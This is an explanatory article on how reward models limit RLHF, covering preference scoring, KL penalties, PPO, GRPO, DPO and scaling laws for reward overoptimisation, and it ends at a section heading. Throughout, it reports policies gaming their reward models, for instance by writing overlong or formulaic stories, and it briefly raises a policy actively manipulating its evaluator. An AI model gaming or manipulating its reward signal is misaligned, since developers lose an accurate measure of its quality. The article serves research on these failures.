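# Reward model size and quality as limits on preference training, and models that judge their own outputs

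## How a reward model is built and used in training

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training a language model to give answers that people prefer. Developers use it where nobody can write down a rule for a good answer, such as for a letter of condolence. People can usually still pick the better of two attempts, so developers use many thousands of these choices to train a second model, the reward model, which gives answers a numerical score. That score then steers the language model's training. The quality of the reward model, and whether it stays accurate as the language model changes, limit what RLHF can achieve.

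### From text prediction to a trained policy

Developers first train a language model on a large part of the public web to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). After this stage, the model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives an example. Llama 3.1 405B, after only this first stage, was given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It produced the name George W. Bush, then went on to the governor of Florida, a law on internet gambling and remarks about the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which had also gone through the later training stages, gave the name and the dates of his two terms, then stopped.

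The standard method for turning a pretrained language model into one that follows instructions has three steps. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used them to build InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. In the first step, which is supervised, about 40 hired contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate those answers, using about 13,000 training prompts. In the second, the contractors ranked between four and nine model outputs from best to worst for each of about 33,000 prompts, and the team trained a reward model to predict which output a contractor would prefer.

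The last step used 31,000 prompts and no human labels. The supervised model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the supervised model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The model being trained is now called the "policy", the reinforcement learning term for a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action. Here, an action is a whole answer. The reward model usually gives each answer a single score, which doesn't show how much each sentence contributed.

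So no person reads the answers that drive the final step. The reward model stands in for the readers.

Laboratories now run more stages than this. The recent training recipes Lambert describes include a good deal of reinforcement learning on mathematics and code, where a program can check the result. Preference reward models are still used for everything a program cannot check. The last training stage of R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, combined both kinds of reward.

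### Turning comparisons into scores

A reward model is usually a language model modified to output a score instead of next-token probabilities. Ouyang and colleagues removed the final layer, which produces those probabilities, from a supervised model and trained the rest to output a single number for a prompt and its answer. The reward model need not be the same size as the policy. Their largest policy had 175 billion parameters (the adjustable weights of the network), while their reward model had 6 billion, partly to save computation and partly because training a reward model at the larger size could be unstable.

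The contractors supply only an order: A over B. To get from order to numbers, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. It assumes that each answer has some hidden positive strength p, and that A beats B with probability p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). If one writes each strength as e raised to a score r, this becomes

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

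Suppose the reward model gives A a score of 1.2 and B a score of 0.2. The difference is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that a labeller would pick A about 73 times in 100. Equal scores give 0.5, and a difference of 3 gives about 0.95. Scores of 101.2 and 100.2 would also give 0.73, because only the difference counts, so a score of 1.2 means nothing on its own. To set a zero point, Ouyang and colleagues shifted the scale so that the contractors' own written answers averaged 0.

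Training then needs a measure of how wrong the predictions are. For each comparison, the loss is

loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)).

In the case above, the loss is about 0.31 if the labeller picked A and about 1.31 if the labeller picked B. Training adjusts the weights to minimise the average loss over all comparisons, which makes the recorded human choices as probable as possible under the model. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs. Ouyang and colleagues processed all the pairs from one prompt together because, when they shuffled the pairs in as separate examples, the reward model overfitted (it fitted the peculiarities of its training set) within a single pass through the data.

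The Bradley-Terry model makes the strong assumption that every answer can be placed on one scale and that disagreement is noise around it. The InstructGPT contractors, whom OpenAI had screened and instructed, agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Some of the remaining disagreement is presumably carelessness and some is real difference in taste, but the formula cannot separate the two. If half of all readers want the short answer and half want the long one, both answers get the same score, as they would if everybody found them equally good. The usual practice also discards how strongly a labeller preferred one answer. Lambert notes that Meta added a term for the margin of preference when it trained Llama 2, then dropped it for Llama 3 because the gains had shrunk.

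### The training objective and the frozen reward model

If the policy simply chased the highest score, it would drift towards whatever the reward model happens to overrate. The reward model has learned from a limited set of answers, and there is no guarantee that its scores mean much for text unlike them. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, use the word "overoptimisation" for the result: beyond some point, further optimisation of the score makes the answers worse by the standard that the score was meant to represent. Developers therefore usually add a penalty for moving away from the starting point. The policy π is trained to maximise

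E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here x is a prompt, y is an answer that the policy wrote, and E is the average over many prompts and answers. π_ref, the reference model, is a copy of the policy from before this stage. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over the policy's own answers. It is zero when the two models give identical probabilities and grows as those probabilities differ more. The coefficient β sets the strength of the KL penalty. An answer twice as likely under the policy as under the reference model contributes log 2, about 0.69, so with β at 0.1 the penalty is about 0.07 units of reward.

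This objective has an exact solution, which Lambert derives:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) only makes the probabilities add up to one. The ideal policy is the old one, with each answer reweighted by the exponential of its reward. Take the two answers from before, scored 1.2 and 0.2, and suppose they were equally likely at the start. With β at 1, A ends up about 2.7 times as likely as B. With β at 0.1, it ends up about 22,000 times as likely. Yet the reward model predicted only that 73 people in 100 would prefer A. Real training approaches this solution without reaching it, but the direction is clear enough: a weak preference can turn into near certainty, and if the score difference was a mistake, the mistake grows by the same factor.

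Freezing the reward model means keeping its weights fixed during this training. The reference model is also frozen, but it is meant to stay fixed because it serves as an anchor. The reward model is frozen for convenience, since this gives the policy a steady target and requires no new labels. The drawback is that the reward model was trained on comparisons of answers from earlier models, while the policy goes on to write answers that those models rarely or never wrote.

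The reward model is frozen during a round of training, but a project may contain several rounds. Ouyang and colleagues note that developers can collect new comparisons on the current best policy, train a new reward model on them, and then train a new policy. Most of the comparison data in their own work, however, came from the supervised models.

### Best-of-n, PPO, GRPO and DPO

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n sampling, which does not train the language model. The language model writes n answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. Selecting answers this way changes the distribution of outputs. The KL distance between the new distribution and the original is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 1.8 when n is 16. This formula makes best-of-n a convenient baseline for comparing training methods, though the same distance need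 not mean the same amount of optimisation.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is the reinforcement learning algorithm that OpenAI used for InstructGPT. The reward model scores each new answer, and another network, the value function, estimates the expected reward. The score minus this estimate is called the "advantage". PPO makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. To keep the steps small, a clipping rule drops a token from the update once its probability has moved more than a set fraction, say 20%, in the desired direction since the answers were sampled.

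Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) removes the value function. The policy writes a group of answers to the same prompt, and the advantage of each is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. The reward can come from a reward model or from a program that checks the answer. Because of this division, two answers with rewards of 0.51 and 0.49 get the same advantages as two with rewards of 1 and 0. With an unreliable reward model, a difference too small to be meaningful can therefore cause as large an update as a big difference would.

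Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has no separate reward model in the loop. It rests on the exact solution above. Solved for the reward, that equation gives r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x), and because the last term is the same for both answers to a prompt, it cancels in the Bradley-Terry difference. The policy's own probabilities can then take the place of the score, and the loss for a pair is

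−log σ(β log(π(y_c|x) / π_ref(y_c|x)) − β log(π(y_r|x) / π_ref(y_r|x))),

with y_c the chosen answer and y_r the rejected one. In its basic form DPO runs on a fixed set of pairs, and the policy writes nothing new during training. Somebody still has to decide which answer in each pair is better. According to Lambert, most of the popular datasets for this kind of training now take those decisions from a strong language model, so an evaluator's errors can enter through the labels even where no reward model appears in the training code.

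### Scores without reasons and verdicts in words

The reward models described so far are scalar, meaning that they take in text and output a single number without explaining it. A judge model is a language model that takes in judging instructions, the user's prompt and one or more answers, then writes an evaluation that ends in a verdict. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang et al., 2024) uses a judging prompt that awards up to five points, adding the first for a relevant response and the last for an expert answer with no extraneous material. The prompt asks for a justification of at most 100 words followed by the total, which a program then extracts. When such a verdict supplies the reward in training, the judge is also called a generative reward model.

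A scalar reward model's criteria are stored in its weights, so changing them requires new comparisons and more training. With a judge, a developer can change some of the criteria in an afternoon by rewriting its instructions, and a capable instruction-following model can attempt the task without special training. However, a judge must generate text for each verdict, and a five-point scale produces many ties where a scalar model would separate the answers. Developers can update either kind of evaluator over time or keep it frozen.

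### Capacity, quality and fixedness

People who call the reward model a bottleneck may mean several things. The simplest is its capacity, which covers how many parameters it has and how many comparisons it has learned from. Gao and colleagues sensibly treat these as separate variables, since a large network trained on few comparisons and a small network trained on many can fail for different reasons.

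Quality here concerns systematic error. Random labelling mistakes partly average out over a large dataset, but a consistent bias does not. If labellers tend to reward length whether or not it helps, more labels from the same people will teach the reward model that bias more precisely, and a bigger network may only fit it better. A reward model is fixed if it is not updated. Even one that is large and accurate when its training ends can lose accuracy later because the policy's answers have changed.

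Making a reward model larger does not correct bias in its training labels. If the model is too small to distinguish sound arguments from merely fluent ones, retraining it regularly helps little.

Yuan and colleagues argue that reward models trained on human preferences may be "bottlenecked by human performance level" and that a separate frozen reward model cannot improve while the policy trains. They say the first limit also applies to DPO, which likewise depends on the size and quality of the preference data. They propose letting the policy judge its own outputs, so that the evaluator changes whenever the policy does.

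The two parts of the complaint are separate problems. Collecting new human comparisons of the current policy's answers would address the frozen reward model, but it would not raise any limit set by human judgment. It is also unclear how low that limit is. People can often recognise a better answer than they could have written, so a limit on human judgment is different from a limit on human performance, and Yuan and colleagues' wording conflates the two. Whether updating an evaluator improves it depends on what it learns from. The claim to test is that human preferences limit the reward model, that freezing it limits it further, and that a model trained on its own judgments can escape both limits.

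## How reward model size limits optimisation

Size is the easiest property of a reward model to vary, because researchers can train one design at many sizes and optimise the same policy against each. The effect is harder to measure, because the reward model's own score keeps rising even after the answers start to get worse. Only an outside judge can show the decline, and plotting a single curve of answer quality would require a large number of human judgments throughout training. Gao and colleagues used a second reward model as the judge instead of people.

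### A reward model in place of human labellers

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" treated the scores of InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the true, or "gold", reward. A policy wrote pairs of answers, and the gold model always marked the higher-scoring one as preferred. This produced 100,000 comparisons. The researchers held back a tenth for testing and used the rest to train "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They excluded two smaller proxies that did little better than chance. The proxies learned only from the gold model's choices, not from its scores.

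The main policy was a GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters, fine-tuned on the InstructGPT demonstrations. The team optimised it against each proxy by best-of-n sampling or PPO and recorded the gold score during optimisation. They shifted all scores so that the starting policy averaged 0, and scaled the gold scores to a variance of 1. A gold reward of 1 therefore means an improvement of one standard deviation.

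One sample question is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a 12-million-parameter proxy, the best of 10 answers was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a sentence about a tornado full of sharp debris, which scored 0.90 on the proxy and −0.34 on the gold model. The best of 30,000 was a definition of a pothole, which scored 0.95 and 0.55. Scores on single questions are this erratic, and the trend appears only in averages over many questions. The example also shows that the gold model is imperfect, since it scored the pothole above the sponge.

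### The two curves and their peaks

On average, the gold reward rises at first and later falls as the policy moves away from its starting point. Gao and colleagues measure the movement by d, the square root of the KL distance. They use the root because KL behaves like a squared distance: for two bell curves of equal width, it grows with the square of the gap between their means. They found that one formula fitted the best-of-n results and another fitted reinforcement learning:

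best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

R is the gold reward. The coefficient α sets how steeply the reward rises, and β sets how fast the gain shrinks. This β is unrelated to the β that sets the strength of the KL penalty in the training objective. Each of the two methods has its own values of α and β, which can't be compared across the formulas.

Each curve has one peak, where the slope is zero. For best-of-n the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak lies at

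d = α/(2β), with gold reward α²/(4β).

(A caption in the paper gives α/(2β) as the maximum score, but that is the distance at which the maximum occurs.) For reinforcement learning the slope is α − β log d − β. Setting it to zero gives log d = α/β − 1, and hence

d = exp(α/β − 1), with gold reward βd.

Under the best-of-n formula, the gold reward falls back to its starting level at twice the distance at which it peaks. Under the reinforcement learning formula, this happens at e (about 2.7) times the peak distance. Any further optimisation produces a policy with a lower gold reward than the initial policy.

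The team found these formulas by trial and error, so the best evidence for them is a successful prediction. They chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000 (a KL distance of about 6), and it still fit when they sampled up to n = 60,000 (a KL distance of about 10). The reinforcement learning formula is less secure because its slope is infinite at d = 0, so it cannot be right near the start. The team kept it because the alternatives with a finite slope extrapolated worse or needed an additional coefficient.

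Theory partly supports the climb. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) studies an idealised model in which the gold rewards of possible answers follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and proves that no policy within a KL distance K of the starting policy can gain more than σ√(2K). This ceiling is proportional to d, as is the first term of both formulas, but the proof does not give the shape of the decline.

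PPO used far more KL distance than best-of-n for the same gain, and it overoptimised at larger distances. This is unsurprising, because a policy can change in many ways that add to the KL distance without affecting either reward. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward, the methods looked much more alike, although PPO started with a larger gap between the two scores and reached a higher peak gold reward.

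### What a larger reward model changes

With the policy and the data held constant, β fell smoothly as the proxy grew in both the reinforcement learning and best-of-n runs. α also changed smoothly with size in the best-of-n runs, but a single value fitted every size in the reinforcement learning runs. These trends were roughly logarithmic, so each doubling of the parameter count shifted a given coefficient by about the same amount.

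An example with invented coefficients shows how a lower β raises the peak gold reward and moves it to a greater KL distance. Suppose a small reward model has α = 1 and β = 0.25 under best-of-n. The gold reward peaks at d = 1/0.5 = 2, a KL distance of 4 or about 147 samples, where it reaches 1/(4 × 0.25) = 1.0. If a larger reward model has the same α but a β of 0.2, the gold reward peaks at d = 2.5, a KL distance of 6.25 or about 1,400 samples, where it reaches 1.25.

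So the larger model raises the highest attainable gold reward by a quarter, and developers can optimise against it for longer before the answers deteriorate. But most of the benefit arrives early. At 147 samples the larger model already gives 2 × (1 − 0.4) = 1.2, and gaining the remaining 0.05 takes nearly ten times as many samples. With the smaller model, going on to 1,400 samples would waste a lot of computation and lower the gold reward slightly, from 1.0 to about 0.94, and the drop would not show in the proxy score.

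Under reinforcement learning, the position of the peak is much more sensitive to β, because β appears in an exponent. With α = 1 again, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.4 (also invented values) moves the peak from d = 2.7 to d = 4.5, or from a KL distance of about 7 to about 20. The gold reward at the peak rises from 1.36 to 1.79.

In this account, a small reward model limits how much the policy can gain, and more optimisation does not raise that limit. A developer without a gold reward can't tell where the limit is, because fitting α and β in the formulas requires gold scores. In real training, someone therefore still has to check the policy's answers by other means.

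### More comparisons

Gao and colleagues also trained proxies on different numbers of comparisons. More data gave higher gold rewards and less overoptimisation, but α and β did not change as smoothly with data as they had with model size. Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size learned almost nothing. Above that, larger proxies generally improved faster.

The team tested whether the threshold was due to too few training steps. A model that cannot tell the answers apart has a loss of log 2, about 0.693. One pass through 2,000 comparisons brought the average loss to 0.686, and four passes through the same 2,000 brought it to 0.684, so repetition hardly helped. The proxies needed new examples: one pass through 8,000 different comparisons brought the loss to 0.655. The team's finding that large models have about the same threshold as small ones is less certain, since they mention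 that other internal results contradicted it.

They also hypothesised that two reward models with equal loss on held-out comparisons would withstand optimisation equally well, regardless of how each had reached that loss. If so, developers could trade parameters against data and judge the result by the loss alone. The plot of loss against gold reward gave only what they call "weak evidence" for this.

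Aouad and colleagues studied the missing data law. Their gold model has 70 billion parameters, and their proxies are Alibaba's open Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then picked the best of up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. The highest gold gain grew roughly as √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. Increasing M 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, raises √(log M) only from 2.5 to 3.6.

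In this theory, the amount of comparison data also limits how much optimisation is useful. In the idealised model, the gain cannot exceed σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)), however far the policy moves, where M is the number of comparisons and p is the fraction of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. With ten times as many comparisons, therefore, at most about 2.3 more units of KL distance are useful.

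The exact form of the law is less certain than the finding that peak reward grows slowly with dataset size. For the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak reward and log M explained 99.0%, and with noisy labels log M fitted slightly better. The tests favoured the square root only for the two larger proxies. The datasets also grew by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons each, so the smallest covered two prompts and the largest covered 1,000. The curve may therefore reflect the benefit of more varied prompts as much as the benefit of more comparisons. Aouad and colleagues neither collected human labels nor trained a policy, so their results do not show whether the law holds for PPO.

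### A larger policy and a KL penalty

Gao and colleagues found no sign that a larger policy exploits a reward model's flaws sooner. They compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters optimised against the same 12-million-parameter proxy. The larger policy started higher and gained less, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL distance, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was almost the same. Repeating the comparison with a 3-billion-parameter proxy gave similar results.

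Results from two sizes are weak evidence for a trend, and a newer result suggests the opposite. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) reports that an 8-billion-parameter policy peaked after fewer training steps than smaller ones when the judge wrote out its reasoning first. The two findings may be compatible, however, because training steps and KL distance are different measures.

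The KL penalty did less than its usual justification suggests. The main PPO runs had none, but Gao and colleagues also tested penalties of various strengths. At a given KL distance, penalised policies had higher proxy scores than unpenalised ones but no higher gold reward. The penalty acted like early stopping, because the policy followed the same gold reward curve but stopped sooner. This can still help if the policy stops before gold reward starts to decline, but it does not raise the peak, as a larger reward model does. The team warn that this result may depend heavily on their training settings, and PPO's clipping rule already slows the policy's movement without an explicit penalty.

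### Why the gold reward falls

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Gao and colleagues use a taxonomy by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant to distinguish several ways this can happen.

The mildest is "regressional" Goodhart, which comes from noise. Suppose the proxy score is the gold reward X plus an independent error Z. Picking the answer with the highest proxy score then selects partly for quality and partly for lucky errors. If both are normally distributed, the expected gold reward of an answer with proxy score s is

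E[X | s] = E[X] + (s − E[X] − E[Z]) · Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)).

With a signal variance of 4 and a noise variance of 1, the fraction is 4/5, so an answer that scores 5 points above average is, on average, 4 points better. If the noise variance rises to 4, only half of the apparent gain is real. Noise of this kind reduces the gain, but the fraction is always positive, so a higher proxy score always means a higher expected gold reward.

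In "extremal" Goodhart, the relation between the proxy and gold rewards breaks down outside the range of the training data, so raising the proxy reward can lower the gold reward. For example, the comparisons might contain answers of 50 to 200 words, with the longer answer usually the better one. The reward model learns to score longer answers higher, which is reasonable within that range. But the policy can write 900-word answers, which get an excellent score even though they are too long for the reader. Gao and colleagues report that they had seen optimised policies write very long answers where people would have preferred short ones.

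This suggests that the gap between the slope of the proxy score and α reflects the regressional effect, and that β mostly reflects the extremal one. A larger reward model, which has a smaller β, would then score unfamiliar answers more accurately. The team did not test this interpretation separately. They infer the extremal effect because the gold reward falls, which simple noise cannot explain.

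They acknowledge a gap in the inference, since the noise formula needs errors that are normally distributed, or small and bounded. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso on heavy-tailed errors, where huge errors are rare but not rare enough to ignore. In that case the highest scores are due almost entirely to error, and an answer picked for such a score is about as good as an average one. The gold reward can then rise and fall back towards its starting level even though the errors are independent of quality, but independent errors would not take it below that level.

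Manheim and Garrabrant's taxonomy also includes a "causal" effect, where the proxy rewards a feature that correlates with quality but does not cause it. For example, informative answers may tend to be long, but lengthening an answer does not make it more informative. Gao and colleagues would expect this effect to look much like noise in these experiments.

Khalaf and colleagues call a rise and fall in gold reward inevitable for best-of-n, but their theorem also allows steady improvement. Under the theorem, the gold reward either moves in one direction as n grows or turns exactly once. Even this is too broad as printed, because the theorem covers any bounded, non-negative gold reward. Let u be an answer's rank by proxy score, from 0 to 1, and let its gold reward be 0.28u − 0.5u² + 0.26u³. The expected gold reward of best-of-n then rises until n = 2, falls until about n = 11 and rises again.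 The theorem's conclusion does hold if the gold reward rises to a single peak and then falls as u increases. That is plausible for many reward models, but it is an assumption about the reward model's errors and has to be checked.

### The same curve under direct preference optimisation

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues found that DPO overoptimises even though it has no separate reward model for the policy to exploit. They trained Pythia models (an open family built for research) of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO and two relatives with different loss functions, IPO and SLiC, and tried seven strengths of KL constraint for each. Their gold standard was the share of summaries that GPT-4 judged better than the summary in the dataset.

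The win rate rose and then fell as KL distance increased. With a loose constraint, most of the 6.9-billion-parameter runs peaked after a quarter of one pass through the data and then got worse. The 1-billion-parameter model began to overoptimise almost immediately. The largest model declined less, and with IPO it showed little or no decline.

In DPO the policy's own probabilities serve as the reward, so a larger policy is also a larger reward model. This result therefore agrees with what Gao and colleagues found for reward model size, and doesn't contradict the finding that policy size hardly matters. The smaller models also relied more on simple cues such as the length of an answer, which explained much more of the implicit reward in the 1-billion-parameter model than in the larger ones. When Rafailov and colleagues added a correction for length, the decline remained, so training was exploiting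 other flaws too.

The reinforcement learning formula fitted the win rates well, with about half the error of a quadratic in the KL distance. A quadratic in d, essentially the best-of-n formula, fitted about equally well. The data therefore support using d and a curve that rises and then falls, but they do not show whether the logarithmic formula is better than the simpler one.

The DPO loss constrains only how the policy treats the two answers in a pair relative to each other. Suppose one labeller preferred answer A to B, another preferred B to A, and the reference model finds A and B equally likely. The loss is then lowest whenever the policy also gives A and B equal probability, whether it gives each 50% or gives each 5% and puts the other 90% on an answer C that no labeller has seen. The data contain no information about whether C is good. In ordinary RLHF, a reward model that overrates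 C does harm only once the policy starts to produce C, but with DPO the error is already in the policy. When Rafailov and colleagues trained small networks on an artificial task with a single preference pair, all three methods they tested moved probability to sequences outside the data.

### How far the result carries

Other groups have reproduced this rise and fall with open models. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) used Pythia policies and proxies with a gold model trained on human preferences, and reported similar trends for reward model size and data. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reports the same pattern under PPO with a 1.3-billion-parameter proxy and a 6.7-billion-parameter gold model from the OPT family.

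The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) calls the pattern "remarkably consistent" across methods and model sizes, which slightly overstates the evidence. In best-of-n, Coste and colleagues found overoptimisation difficult to observe with the number of samples they could feasibly draw, so they flipped a quarter of the labels to make it visible. The largest IPO model also barely declined. These results suggest that the curve is common, but that performance may never start to decline when a decent reward model is used with moderate optimisation.

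The greatest weakness of the original experiment is its gold reward, the InstructGPT reward model, which is itself a proxy for human judgment. The experiment measures only the gap between two models and misses every case where the labellers chose an answer that merely looked good. The gold and proxy models also share an architecture and may make the same mistakes, which the experiment counts as successes. The true loss from overoptimisation could therefore be larger than the curves show.

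Another limitation is that the largest proxy had only 3 billion parameters and came from the GPT-3 generation. Aouad and colleagues use a more recent gold model, but their largest proxy is hardly bigger. If the logarithmic trend continued far enough, β would reach zero, which would mean a reward model that no amount of optimisation could exploit. The experiments don't support extrapolating that far.

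The taxonomy's last category, "adversarial" Goodhart, covers a policy that actively manipulates its reward model. Gao and colleagues judged their models too weak to do this, and they warn that the scaling laws may no longer hold once a policy can.

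## Whether a larger or more accurate reward model trains a better policy

Gao and colleagues could isolate the effect of reward model size because another model supplied all the preferences. Developers who paid for human labels usually chose one size and kept it. OpenAI used 6-billion-parameter reward models throughout for InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues found training unstable with a 175-billion-parameter reward model, which mattered more because they initialised PPO's value function from the reward model.

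It is unclear how much more accurate a larger reward model would have been than the small one. Ouyang and colleagues split their labellers into five groups, trained reward models on four groups and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted 69.6% of the held-out group's choices, and 72.4% of the choices of labellers they had learned from. Labellers agreed with each other about 73% of the time, but a reward model could score higher than that. A predictor that always picked the majority's choice would match an individual labeller about 73% of the time if labellers were unanimous on some comparisons and evenly split on the rest, and about 84% of the time if every comparison divided them in the same proportion. A larger reward model might therefore have gained anywhere from almost nothing to about 11 points.

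OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) describes seven reward models with 160 million to 13 billion parameters, trained on 8,000 to 64,000 human comparisons of summaries. Doubling the number of comparisons raised accuracy on held-out pairs by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the model size raised it by about 1.8. Over the full ranges, that comes to about 3 points from more data and 11 from larger models. The 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on all the data began to approach the accuracy of a single human.

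These figures measure accuracy on a fixed set of comparisons. The same project found that the reward model's scores became anti-correlated with human preferences once the policy was optimised far enough against it, even though its test accuracy was respectable.

### Larger judges for creative writing

Raychev and colleagues measured the effect on the policy itself, in creative writing, where no program can check an answer. They took pairs of Reddit stories written for the same prompt and treated the story with more votes as the preferred one. They fine-tuned a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters on 21,000 of these pairs to serve as the gold judge, and its choices matched the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. They then used the gold judge to relabel about 21,800 pairs and trained proxy judges with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters on those labels.

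The team trained two versions of the judge at each size. They trained the answer-only version, which names the better story immediately, by supervised learning on the gold judge's verdicts. They trained the reasoning version, which writes an analysis before its verdict, with GRPO, rewarding it for matching the gold judge's verdict.

The team trained the policies, which had 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, with online DPO. In this method, the policy writes two new answers to each prompt during training, and a judge decides which one the policy should learn to prefer. The judge saw each pair in both orders, and the team dropped pairs where the two verdicts cancelled out. Every ten steps, the team saved a batch of stories, had the gold judge compare them, and converted the results into Elo ratings. Elo is the Bradley-Terry model on another scale, where a 400-point gap means odds of 10 to 1.

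A 4-billion-parameter policy reached a peak gold rating of 1488 when trained with an answer-only judge of the same size, 1549 with the 8-billion judge and 1719 with the 14-billion judge. The 231-point gap between the first and last means that the gold judge would prefer the story from the larger judge's policy about 79% of the time. Enlarging the judge can thus be worthwhile even up to 3.5 times the size of the policy. Reasoning judges improved less consistently with size, as the policy peaked at 1507 with the 8-billion version but only 1451 with the 14-billion version.

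When scores are averaged over each run's five best snapshots, doubling the size of an answer-only judge was associated with a gain of about 136 points, and doubling the size of the policy with a gain of about 176. For reasoning judges, the gains were 116 and 119. These estimates come from a linear regression with six coefficients fitted to 16 runs, so they describe this experiment and are no basis for budgeting another. The better way to divide parameters between policy and judge also differed between the two types of judge. With 12 billion parameters in total and an answer-only judge, an 8-billion policy with a 4-billion judge scored 1645, while the reverse arrangement scored 1513. With a reasoning judge, the larger judge and smaller policy did better, by 1488 to 1402.

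It is also unclear whether the larger judges raised the highest rating the policy could reach or only helped it improve faster. The six highest-rated runs all peaked between steps 420 and 460, and the record ends at about step 460. In a separate test with an answer-only judge, the team lowered β from 0.1 to 0.002, which weakened the DPO constraint that keeps the policy near its starting point. The peak gold rating rose from about 380 to 1122. If the policy had already been overoptimised, a weaker constraint should have made it worse, so more optimisation would probably still have improved the policy in those runs.

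### When the more accurate judge trains the worse policy

At every size, the reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge's labels more often than the answer-only judges did. Yet the policies trained with reasoning judges had lower peak ratings in seven of eight matched settings. Across all eight, their peaks were 126 points lower on average. The exception was the smallest policy, with 0.6 billion parameters, which peaked at 1048 with a reasoning judge and 1013 with an answer-only one. The largest policy had the largest gap, 302 points.

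Accuracy was a poor predictor of policy quality even within one kind of judge. Raychev and colleagues saved a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge at several points in its training and used each version to train a policy. The version saved after 250 steps was 79.2% accurate and trained a better policy than the version saved after 300 steps, which was 82.3% accurate.

One run shows how this can happen. A 4-billion policy trained by a reasoning judge of the same size reached a gold rating of 803 at step 320. By step 460 its rating under its own judge had risen further, from 1808 to 1972, while its gold rating had dropped to 501. A policy trained by an off-the-shelf reasoning judge with only 60% accuracy was ahead at that point, with 542. (These ratings come from a separate set of comparisons and are not on the same scale as the ones above.)

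Ten steps earlier, however, the off-the-shelf judge's policy had been well behind, at 414 against 577. A run's highest rating is partly luck if ratings can jump by over 100 points in ten steps. Averaging each run's five best snapshots reduces this problem, and the answer-only judges still came out ahead in seven of eight settings, by 107 points on average. But the 95% interval excluded zero in only five of the eight, and the intervals come from resampling the recorded comparisons. Nobody repeated the training runs, so the variation between runs is unknown.

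Static accuracy counts every wrong verdict equally, but some mistakes matter more in training. In DPO, a wrong label changes the gradient by β times the gradient of the log-probability margin between the two answers, so the damage depends on which pair the judge gets wrong. Suppose two judges are each wrong on a fifth of pairs. One makes unrelated mistakes, which push the policy in different directions and partly cancel. The other always prefers a story with a twist ending, so its mistakes all push the policy the same way, and the policy will soon write little but twist endings. Raychev and colleagues offer the gradient argument as a possible explanation and did not measure how much of the gap it explains.

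The experiment can't show that reasoning caused the worse results. The two kinds of judge differ in training method as well as format, and the gold judge is also an answer-only Qwen3 model, so some of the answer-only judges' advantage may come from their similarity to it. The team ran a small check with a different judge, a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, on stories from the best snapshots in two settings. It preferred the answer-only policy's story in 42 of 80 comparisons: 17 of 40 where the judges had 4 billion parameters, and 25 of 40 where they had 14 billion.

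Raychev and colleagues call this check inconclusive. It does leave open which kind of judge is better, but it is hard to reconcile with an advantage as large as the gold judge's ratings imply. In those two settings the gold ratings differ by 135 and 269 points, which corresponds to winning about 69% and 83% of comparisons, or roughly 60 of the 80. The observed number of wins was 42, or 52.5%, with a 95% interval from 42% to 63%.

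The stories also lost variety, which the high gold ratings did not reflect. When the policy and judge both had 4 billion parameters, 94% of the stories the answer-only policy wrote at its peak began with the same line. A judge that compares two stories at a time cannot detect this repetition, but a reader who asked for ten stories would notice it.

### Smaller gains in mathematics, code and medicine

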